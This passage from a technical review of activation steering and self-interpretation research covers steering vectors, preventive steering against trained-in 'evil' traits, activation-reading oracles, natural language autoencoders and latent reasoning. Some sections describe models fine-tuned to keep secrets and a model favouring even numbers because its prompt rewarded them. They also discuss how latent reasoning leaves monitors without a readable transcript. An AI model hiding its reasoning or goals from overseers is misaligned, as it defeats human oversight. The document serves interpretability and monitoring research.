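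| Maths accuracy (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on every token | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Vector on a few prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |

Steering every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. A maths solution has many steps, full steering disturbs all of them, and one bad step spoils the answer. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is short, the same vectors lowered scores by 12 to 33 points.

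The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long because they included worked examples, and this exposed a weakness of steering only four tokens. A longer prompt leaves those tokens a smaller share of the attention, as it does for a learned prefix. On the two Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors scored 0.36 and 0.49 for steering on these prompts, while full steering scored 0.66 and 0.64. On Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vector scored higher than full steering, 1.04 to 0.75. Prompting did best on all three models.

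Vectors did have an advantage over prompting when the user's message opposed the target concept. Bao and colleagues added requests to suppress the concept, like those a user might write to get around an operator's settings. Prompting was the easiest method to override, and full steering at full strength was the hardest. The prompt-only vectors were less robust than full steering at full strength but kept far more of the model's accuracy.

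### Steering the first tokens and then stopping

Prefix Steering applies a difference-of-means vector, which needs no special training, for a few positions starting at the last prompt token. One-token steering applies the vector only at that token, while five-token steering also applies it at the first four tokens of the answer.

Zhu and Zhu tested this on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three tasks were behavioural: refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment and writing politely. For these, they measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The other two tasks required the final answer to competition maths problems in either a LaTeX box or plain text, and they measured capability by accuracy on those problems. They chose the layer and strength on 50 held-out examples, taking the setting with the most control that kept at least 80% of the unsteered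 model's capability.

One-token and five-token steering often kept most of the control that full steering gave, and they preserved more capability. Five tokens generally gave more control than one, but somewhat lower accuracy. In one example, a hook on the last prompt token made the model begin its reply to a request for drug synthesis steps with "Sorry", and the model then refused without further steering. A refusal follows naturally from that opening, so this result is less surprising than those on the formatting tasks, where the effect had to last through the whole solution before it showed in the final line.

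Prompting still did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control for refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, which would make a prompt for a box easier to follow than one for plain text. If they are right, steering is most useful when a model tends not to follow the instruction in a prompt.

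The experiments on OLMo 3 7B also included gradually reducing the steering strength and two published methods that adapt it at each token. Some of these policies, like full steering, achieved more control than a short prefix in several settings, but none consistently beat it on both control and capability.

The comparison may be a little unfair to full steering. The four strengths available for additive steering were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation. A vector added hundreds of times probably needs finer adjustment than one added once, and its best strength could easily lie between two of these values.

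### Trading duration against strength

Fewer steered positions call for a higher strength, and Zhu and Zhu derive how much higher for a single attention head. Adding αv to a position changes its value by α times a fixed vector, and the head's output changes by that amount multiplied by the position's share of the attention. Steering a set of positions therefore changes the output in proportion to α times their combined share. To get the same change from just one of them, the strength has to be

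β = α × (attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on the one position).

If attention is spread equally over 128 positions, a strength of 0.1 at every position corresponds to 0.1 × 128 = 12.8 at a single position. If that position drew twice as much attention as each of the others, it would receive 2/129 of the total, and a strength of 0.1 × 129/2 = 6.45 would be enough.

The match is only approximate because v also changes the keys, and the error grows with how strongly the current query responds to that change.

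The rule still doesn't determine which strength gives the best behaviour. Full steering changes the information later tokens get from earlier ones, but it also adds the vector directly to each new token, and the altered activations then feed into every later layer and position. A perfect match to full steering would also reproduce any loss of capability it causes. Zhu and Zhu therefore choose strengths for behaviour by testing rather than by the rule.

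The vector's size is another obstacle, since a strength of 12.8 here makes it nearly 13 times as long as a typical activation. In a model that normalises activations before attention, adding it at right angles to the token's activation would shrink the token's original content to about 8% of its former size. Raising the strength further hardly changes the normalised result, so one position cannot make up for an unlimited number of others.

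### Behaviours, models and inputs

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering vectors are most reliable for traits that affect the overall structure and style of a text, and least effective for unconventional styles or ones that appear only in particular places. A vector added at every token suits a trait that should affect the whole answer, but is a poor fit for something that should happen only once.

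A vector's clearest advantage over prompting is adjustable intensity. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to express a medium degree of an emotion, the emotion appeared in 74.6% of open-ended answers, and asking for a high degree raised this only to 77.5%. Adding examples to the prompts raised these rates to 84.6% and 87.3%. With a vector at layers 16 and 17, increasing the strength from 3 to 5 raised the rate from 50.3% to 74.5% but lowered fluency from 4.8 to 4.3 out of 5. The vector therefore gave a wider range than prompting, although prompting reached a higher maximum rate.

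The effect of steering also depends on the language of the input. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and then gave Gemma-2-2B instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference-of-means vector added as much of the target concept as it had in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58 points out of 2, and only 46% of the overall improvement remained. Prompting kept all of its improvement, and the all-layer replacement model kept 92%. A steering strength chosen on one kind of input can therefore be too high for another, even when the vector still represents the right concept.

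### Steering during training

Developers can also apply a steering vector only during fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this method, preventive steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for training data that might teach a model an unwanted trait. A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait. A hook adds the unwanted trait's vector throughout fine-tuning, and the developer removes the hook before using the model.

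Steering a model towards an unwanted trait during training can prevent the weights from acquiring that trait. As a simplified example, suppose that reproducing the training data requires an activation of 10 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 8. If the steering vector supplies 8 instead, training doesn't need to change the weights in that direction, and the activation returns to 2 once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 12, the activation rises to 14, and training changes the weights to lower it by 4. Removing the vector then leaves the activation at −2, lower than where it started.

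Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, looked for this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while training it on malicious answers. Without the vector, the training signal moved activations further along the "evil" direction, and with the vector it moved them back. The training signal also pushed against a random vector of the same length, but that vector left 98% of the trait in place. Removing this part of the training signal weakened the protection without eliminating it, so the push does not fully explain the protection.

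Grant and colleagues scored the trained models for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. After training on intensely malicious answers, the score was 91.7 without preventive steering and 33.3 with it. After training on moderately malicious answers, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. When they took a model that already had the trait and continued training it on the intensely malicious answers, its score ended 61 points lower with preventive steering than without it.

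Preventive steering also blocks learning that the developer may want. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit the model should learn. Training without steering made 99.4% of the model's text uppercase, but preventive steering at the same strength cut this to 50.8%. Higher strengths almost completely prevented the evil trait but also blocked the capitals.

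Inoculation prompting, which adds a written instruction to behave badly during training and removes it afterwards, can have a similar effect. With strengths matched on the capital-letter test, it reduced the evil scores to 31.6 and 2.0, about the same as the vector. It was much less effective on a model that already had the trait. The version that drew on three prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points, while the vector lowered it by 61. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better in milder cases.

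Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found weaker protection against other traits. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised trait levels from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained when they trained with the strongest steering.

| Trait after preventive steering (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
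|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 59.8 | 27.9 | 76.4 |
| Hallucination | 77.3 | 94.6 | 70.0 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues chose the layer for the 14B model by scaling up from the layer used in the 7B model. Even so, hallucination stayed at 70% or more on every model, so success with an evil persona doesn't mean success with every trait.

Capability changed little. Accuracy on MMLU, another multiple-choice exam, varied by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths in any series of runs, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (2025) extended the method to teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects on harmless training data. According to Tang and colleagues, Chen and Arditi prefer steering during training because it preserves MMLU accuracy. MMLU does not measure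 other changes, including shifts in how often the models refused harmful requests.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors while the models were answering. This brought both traits below 6% on every model. Coherence was usually above 89%, but it dropped to 40% when they steered Llama against hallucination. They used the original models, which already had little of either trait, and they measured MMLU only for preventive steering. We therefore can't tell from these results which method would reduce capability less for the same reduction in a trait.

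## What happens when a model's own activations are returned as input?

The vectors discussed so far came from prior training or from averaging over other texts. Researchers can also use the same entry points to feed a model an activation from its own run. Most do this so that the model will put the activation into words, and others so that it can continue reasoning from the activation without writing anything down.

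### Asking the model what an activation means

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced a method called Patchscopes in 2024, and Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced SelfIE in the same year. The basic procedure needs no training:

1. Run the model on a text and copy the activation at one layer and one token, often the last.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, such as "The meaning of X is".
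3. Run the second prompt, but put the copied activation in place of the placeholder's embedding, or in place of its activation at a later layer.
4. Let the model continue the text, and read the continuation as a description of the activation.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* that the copied vector acts as a soft prompt one position long. But nobody has trained it for that role, and an activation from a middle layer can have a much larger or smaller norm than the token embedding it replaces. SelfIE therefore multiplies the vector by a scale α. The best scale varies from vector to vector, and a small change in scale can produce a fluent description unrelated to the activation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used SelfIE as a baseline in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where they tried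 five scales from 1 to 50 and counted only the best description.

### A small trained adapter

Pepper and colleagues train the scale and add a trained vector b:

f(h) = αh + b.

For Llama-3.1-8B, this adapter has 4,097 parameters, and the model stays frozen. Each training example pairs a vector with a description. Some vectors are directions from sparse autoencoders, which already have labels. Others are the model's activations on prompts to talk about one of 49,637 Wikipedia topics, minus the average activation over those prompts. Training adjusts α and b to raise the probability the model gives the correct description when f(h) is at the placeholder.

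On topics left out of training, descriptions pointed to the right topic 1.3% of the time without an adapter, 79.4% with one, and 93.7% with a larger adapter that had a full matrix in place of α. But the larger adapter overfitted on sparse-autoencoder directions, and the smaller one transferred better between datasets. For a prompt about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", all five descriptions from a trained adapter mentioned backpropagation or automatic differentiation, terms the prompt did not contain.

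The vector b accounts for about 85% of the reduction in training loss, measured on held-out sparse-autoencoder labels. Since b is the same for every activation, it can't carry information about any particular one, so much of the reduction probably comes from learning what labels generally look like. The topic results are better evidence that the model uses information in the activation, because a constant vector could not distinguish between topics.

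### Training the model that explains

Fine-tuning the explaining model lets it learn more. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe directions inside Llama-3.1-8B, using existing sparse-autoencoder labels as the correct answers. They also trained models to predict how replacing an activation or removing part of the prompt would affect an answer.

The researchers expected a model to explain its own internals better than another model could. On held-out directions, a copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the labels, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 40.1 for SelfIE. The copy's lead over Qwen was wider on complete activations, which none of the explainers had seen in training. On that test, which scores how well a description predicts where in a text the vector will be active, the copy scored 49.7, Qwen 21.1 and SelfIE 43.3. But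 Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the target model, did as well as the copy on both tests. The advantage therefore seems to come from representing information in a similar way to the target model, which a close relative also does.

Activation Oracles answer questions about activations instead of producing a fixed kind of description. They build on LatentQA, a 2024 project in which Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions about another run's hidden instructions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues set out to build an oracle that could handle many kinds of question. The oracle's prompt gives the activations' layer number, then one placeholder per activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

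After the oracle's second layer, a hook adds each captured activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

This norm matching is the same scaling Vitenko uses for steering vectors, with the strength set to 1. It lets the oracle take activations from any layer, or differences between activations, with no need to tune the scale. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to h because replacing h made the activations grow too large during training.

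Each open-model oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the captured activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The hardest tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one set, each model gave hints about a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. In another set, the prompt contained an encoded instruction that the model followed but would not reveal. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation-reading method. The oracles' training included no activations from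 fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses wrong without expressing doubt, because its training doesn't reward expressing uncertainty.

### From activation to text and back

A question can suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by producing a description without a question, and they need no labelled answers for their main training stage. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a scaled activation h as a token embedding and writes a short text. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and outputs a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. (Vitenko's edited steering vectors came from a pair of networks like this.)

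Copies of the original model wrote nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training the verbaliser on summaries of the preceding text. After this stage, the reconstructions captured 30% to 40% of the variation among activations. Further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

The descriptions have helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the message gave any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

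The researchers also tested whether a description captured something the model used. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, reconstructed the vectors for both versions, and added the difference between them at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edited words did not refer to odd or even answers, so the edit can't have worked simply by promoting the words it contained. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

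Descriptions also contain false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

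### Where does the answer come from?

A verbaliser is a language model, so its answers can include information from its own training. Given an activation from "the currency of the United States", it might answer "dollar" because the vector encodes "dollar", or because it recovered only "United States" and supplied "dollar" itself. In the second case, the answer would reveal nothing about the target model except its input text.

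Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared verbalisers with a baseline that received no activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the text and the question for six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations. It answered 64% correctly, the same as a LatentQA verbaliser. Patchscopes scored 38%, even though a correct answer from any layer counted. Correct answers to these questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser reads the target model's knowledge.

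Fictional people make a better test. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on invented biographies, then asked the verbaliser about the activations those people's names produced. When a person's country fitted their name, the LatentQA verbaliser was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer gave a clue, and to zero when both the names and the attributes were made up.

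They also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target model. The LatentQA verbaliser still gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of this. The higher figures suggest that the verbaliser recognised the name and answered from its own training.

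Better training reduces the problem. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, in which the prompt contained only the person's name. Their oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained open model. The oracles had no other access to the invented facts, so they must have extracted something from the activations, but at 14% accuracy any single answer is still unreliable.

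In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing then found cases where descriptions of a model's activations were more useful to it than the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the document. It had apparently registered these traits while predicting text but could not report them when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so the text did contain the clues. Descriptions may be most useful for information that a model picks up but cannot or will not report.

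### Recognisable descriptions that don't settle the facts

Natural language autoencoders are usually judged by how well the reconstructor recovers the activation. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no such score can guarantee a description that readers will understand correctly. If a verbaliser swapped the words "cat" and "dog" throughout and its reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions would be as good as before, but the descriptions would mislead every reader.

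Denamganaï tested two released autoencoders on about 95 conversations each. For every conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed in one or two details. A judge then tried to rank the true account first, using only the autoencoder's description. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the performance with shuffled descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking.

The judge closed only 12% of that distance for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the transcript. Yet monitors could use the Qwen descriptions to tell which conversation an activation came from, closing 58% to 74% of the distance on that task. Training explains this pattern well, because it compares the reconstruction with one target activation and never requires the description to rule out similar but false accounts.

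A reader can check what happened in the conversation from the transcript, so descriptions would be more valuable for facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. Denamganaï established this by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing saw little improvement on a similar hint test, no matter how they changed the training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe suggests that, at least for these two models, the activations do contain this information but the verbaliser leaves it out. The two hint tests use different prompts and models, so both explanations could be right.

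### Reducing invention

One remedy is to separate reading the activation from answering the question. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reconstruct the source text from a single activation. Training favors reconstructions that preserve the original's gist, details, names and numbers. A second model then answers questions from the reconstruction, without receiving the activation. Inspecting the reconstruction can show whether an error came from the reading or the answering.

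Zhao and colleagues retrained or reran earlier methods on the same short texts. The table gives the fraction of questions about gist and detail that each method answered correctly. Each model read its own activations.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
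| Text reconstruction, before preference training | 0.458 | 0.473 |
| Text reconstruction, after four rounds of it | 0.608 | 0.587 |

The reconstructions also became more repetitive. After four rounds, 28% of the Llama reconstructions and 56% of the Mistral ones were mostly repeated phrases. The method also aims to recover the input, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had considered the less interesting part of what an activation might reveal. It reduces invented details but doesn't show what the model concluded from the text.

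Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded their verbaliser for claims that a judge model could confirm and penalised false ones. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A judge can't check claims about the model's thinking against the text, so the reward applies directly only to claims about the input.

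Concept Lens, from Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, takes the decision away from free-form generation. It builds on lenses, which convert an activation into a ranked list of single tokens. Suppose a prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A lens on a middle layer might show "black", which could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". Concept Lens works in two stages:

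1. **Propose.** The model completes high-ranking tokens into candidate phrases, with the original prompt as context.
2. **Score.** The model reads each candidate in a fixed passage that then states that Paris is the capital of France. The method records the activations on that unrelated sentence, subtracts their usual background, and measures how closely the resulting direction matches the original activation.

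The second stage gives a phrase no credit for being easy for the model to generate. This method feeds the candidate phrase into the model, never the original activation, and compares the resulting activation with the original.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that referred indirectly to an intermediate concept. Averaged over five models, the right phrase appeared in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with one lens and 54.5% with another. An earlier method that compares activations with a predefined list of concepts scored 21.7%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore happen because the first stage doesn't generate the right phrase. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also moved the model's answers towards those associated with the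 new concept, which is evidence that the model uses these directions.

### Reasoning with vectors instead of words

A model can also take its own activation as its next input without anyone trying to interpret it. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that does this, called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In Coconut's latent mode, the model uses the last layer's output directly as the next input embedding instead of picking a token. After a set number of these steps, it switches back and writes its answer in words.

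A standard model has never received its own final-layer activations as an input embedding, so Hao and colleagues fine-tune it in stages. For a maths solution with three written steps, the model first learns to write all three. The next stage replaces the first step with one or two returned vectors, and the model learns to write the other two steps and the answer. Later stages replace the second step and then the third. The loss covers only the remaining text, but its gradient passes back through the returned vectors, so the model learns to put information in them that helps predict that text. This training is slow because each vector depends on the one before it, whereas written reasoning is known in advance and the model can process every position at once.

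With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut solved 34.1% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 42.9% for training on written reasoning and 16.5% for training on answers alone. On a logic task that requires finding a path through a network of made-up categories, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%. Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written sentence gives only one. When they converted a vector from a maths problem into its most likely tokens, they found intermediate results from more than one way of solving it.

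*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) supports this idea in theory. It proves that a two-layer transformer can decide whether one node in a graph is reachable from another by storing all the nodes reached so far in a single vector. The number of vector steps needed is at most the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. The proof constructs suitable weights, so it doesn't establish how a given trained model uses such vectors.

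Hao and colleagues' own control experiment casts doubt on how much the returned vectors matter. They kept the staged training but replaced the vectors with an identical filler token at each step. The model still scored 96.6% on the logic task, almost as much as with real vectors, but its maths score dropped from 34.1% to 24.1%. The returned vectors therefore helped with arithmetic, while nearly all of the gain on logic came from the training. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that disturbing Coconut's vectors changed its answers much less than disturbing written reasoning did, and that Coconut models tended to exploit shortcuts in biased training data.

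When vectors replace a model's written reasoning, people can no longer read it to check for mistakes or bad intentions. Written reasoning is an imperfect record, but it can shape the answer because later tokens attend to it. Denamganaï notes that an autoencoder's description doesn't shape the answer, because a separate model writes it afterwards. Monitors would have to rely on such descriptions, or on probes for properties they already knew to look for. Denamganaï's judge recovered little from descriptions of ordinary conversations, where a transcript was available for comparison. With latent reasoning, monitors would have no transcript of the reasoning to check a description against.

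## Can reading and steering be joined in a feedback loop?

A monitor can pass its reading of a model's activations to a program that steers the model, instead of to a person. In a simple version, the program repeats these steps for every token:

1. **Read.** Take the activation h at a chosen layer and compute a reading, w·h, where the direction w usually comes from a probe.
2. **Compare.** Subtract the reading from a target to get the error, e.
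3. **Set the strength.** In proportional control, the simplest rule, α = Ke, where K is a fixed number called the gain.
4. **Inject.** Replace h with h + αv.
5. **Read again** at the next token.

The same steps can run from layer to layer within one token. Several such loops have steered models with less damage than constant steering. But a loop controls only the reading, and the behaviour changes with it only if the reading tracks something that v can change.

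### Gains that settle and gains that overshoot

Suppose the target is 10 and the reading starts at 0. Half of any reading carries over to the next token, and each unit of steering strength adds 1, so

next reading = 0.5 × reading + K × (10 − reading).

With a gain of 0.4, the first error is 10, so the controller adds 4. At the next token, half of that 4 remains and the controller adds 2.4 for the new error of 6, for a total of 4.4. With a gain of 1.2, the first correction takes the reading to 12, past the target of 10, and the controller must then lower it.

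| Gain | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.44 | settles at 4.44 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 3.6 | 9.48 | swings, then settles at 7.06 |
| 1.6 | 16 | −1.6 | 17.76 | swings grow without limit |

Both gains that settle leave the value below 10. A proportional controller pushes only while there is an error, and at 4.44 its push of 2.22 replaces the half that fades. Engineers call the remaining gap a steady-state error. A higher gain makes it smaller but causes larger swings.

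An integral term removes the gap by also responding to the sum of past errors. If we add 0.2 times that sum to the controller with a gain of 0.4, the readings become 4, 6.4 and 7.84, and each further step closes 40% of the remaining distance to 10. The sum can cause overshoot, because it continues to affect the output after the error reaches zero. A derivative term counters this by responding to the change in the error since the last step. When the error is shrinking quickly, this term is negative and slows the approach.

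### Controllers that run across layers

A controller with all three terms is called a PID controller. Nguyen and colleagues use one to compute a steering vector u(k) for each layer k:

u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i [e(0) + … + e(k − 1)] + K_d [e(k) − e(k − 1)].

Here the error e(k) is the difference-of-means vector at layer k, so the proportional term alone gives ordinary difference-of-means steering. The integral term adds the differences from all earlier layers, and the derivative term adds the change since the previous layer.

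In the sequential version, the program steers the example prompts at one layer before measuring the remaining difference at the next. This feedback runs across layers, but only while the program is computing the vectors, so steering a user's prompt is still open-loop.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. On Gemma-2-2B, 4.17% of continuations were toxic without steering, 0.68% with a sequential method using only the proportional term, and 0.51% with all three terms. The figures for Llama-3-8B were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the proportional term. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

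The stability guarantee covers only the average error over the example prompts, so an individual prompt can behave differently. The proofs also assume that each layer, combined with the proportional correction, shrinks the average error by at least a fixed factor, and that the integral gain is small enough. Even then, the integral term cancels only disturbances in directions that the layer's response can reach. For the derivative term, the proof shows only that it does not increase the first overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues chose the gains one at a time, which they acknowledge may miss the best combination.

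Skifstad and colleagues built a version, S-PID, that reads the activations of the prompt being processed and corrects them at each layer. They compared it with the offline vectors and with their own controller, A-LQR, which also plans ahead. At each layer, A-LQR uses a matrix to estimate how a small change in the activation will alter the next layer's output, then computes corrections that move the activations toward the target while keeping the injected vectors small.

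| Toxic continuations (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| PID, vectors computed offline | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| S-PID, corrected during the run | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| A-LQR, corrected during the run | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Reading the current activations made almost no difference to PID on two of the models and a large difference on Qwen. However, S-PID also defines its target differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A-LQR did best on all three models, though its text had slightly higher perplexity than S-PID's. Skifstad and colleagues report that S-PID often caused large jumps in perplexity on smaller models.

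Stronger control for truthfulness more clearly reduced performance on another benchmark. A-LQR raised Qwen2.5-14B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53.2 to 76.3, but lowered its MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 71.7%.

A-LQR computes its matrices once and reuses them for every prompt, which assumes that a layer responds similarly to different activations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the matrices for different prompts scored about 0.8 in early and late layers of Gemma-2-2B, but only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject. Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error, but the limit depends on a constant they estimated from sampled runs, so the error on an unusual prompt could exceed it.

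### A controller that runs across tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use feedback to decide which tokens to steer. Their controller, CLABS, keeps the strength fixed and sets the probability of steering each token. It measures how far the activation lies along the steering direction, in standard deviations from its usual value, and compares this with a target of 0.75. The probability is

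p = p₀ + 1.0e + 0.2ē,

cut off at 0 and 1, where ē is a running average of the error over roughly the last five tokens. An error of 0.3 on the current token adds 30 percentage points to the probability, and a recent average of 0.5 adds another 10. The researchers adjust p₀ so that the controller steers a chosen fraction of tokens overall.

They tested CLABS on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering away from toxicity or towards fear or sadness. When few tokens were steered, CLABS changed behaviour two to three times as much as steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. On the emotion tasks, steering about half the tokens achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. CLABS also degraded the text less than random choice or steering every token. On general instructions, with half the tokens steered away from toxicity, Gemma's perplexity was 23.9 with CLABS and 30.2 with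 random choice, compared with 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered.

The running average contributed less than the reading itself. A simpler closed-loop rule steers whenever the current reading falls below a threshold, and it had a perplexity of 24.5 in the same test. In comparisons with the unsteered model, judges preferred this rule's answers about as often as they preferred those of CLABS. The average helped most when the controller could steer only a few tokens.

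Eshraghi and colleagues warn that a loop like this can oscillate or drift, and they prove that theirs is stable under a model like the worked example above. If a fraction φ of the reading carries over and steering a token adds g to the next reading, their condition requires φ − gK to lie between 0 and 1, with a further limit on the integral gain. In the example, φ is 0.5 and g is 1, so φ − gK is 0.1, −0.7 and −1.1 for the three gains, and only the first meets the condition. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it excludes the second gain, with which the loop eventually settles.

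Because ē is an average that discounts old errors, it reduces the steady-state error but doesn't remove it. If such an average replaced the sum in the example, at the same gain of 0.2, the reading would settle at 5.45 instead of 10. The benefit is that an error early in a long answer doesn't keep affecting the steering hundreds of tokens later.

The proof covers only this linear model, which may be a poor fit for a real language model. Eshraghi and colleagues read and steer at the same layer, and a hook there does not change the cached keys and values of that layer or the layers below it. An injection can therefore affect later readings only by changing which words the model writes. Not every injection may change a word, so a constant effect per injection is a rough approximation.

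Another safeguard limits the steering by its effect on the output. At each token, *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the largest strength from a fixed list that keeps the next-token probabilities within a set distance of the unsteered ones. This guards against sudden damage, but many small shifts could still add up over a long answer.

### Why a direction that predicts need not control

Correctness is a harder target than toxicity or fear, which are visible in the words of a text and can be steered by promoting those words. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies correctness in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, so each pass produces another set of activations to read.

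On logic puzzles, a probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. It ranked attempts that would end in a right answer above those that would end in a wrong one 75.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Part of the probe's accuracy came from detecting hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities combined with facts about the question did as well as the probe. But when Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe still ranked 74% of 73 pairs correctly. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was also in the text.

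Kirin then tried to turn the reading into better answers, choosing the steering direction in seven ways. Four came from existing activations or probes:

- the probe's weights
- the same weights, rescaled to suit the activations
- the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the direction in which a probe's score rises fastest.

The other three came from small trained networks, and none gave a consistent gain on new questions. One network, trained by reinforcement learning, earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. The injections did affect the output, and their effects lasted about 32 tokens, so a faulty hook did not cause these results.

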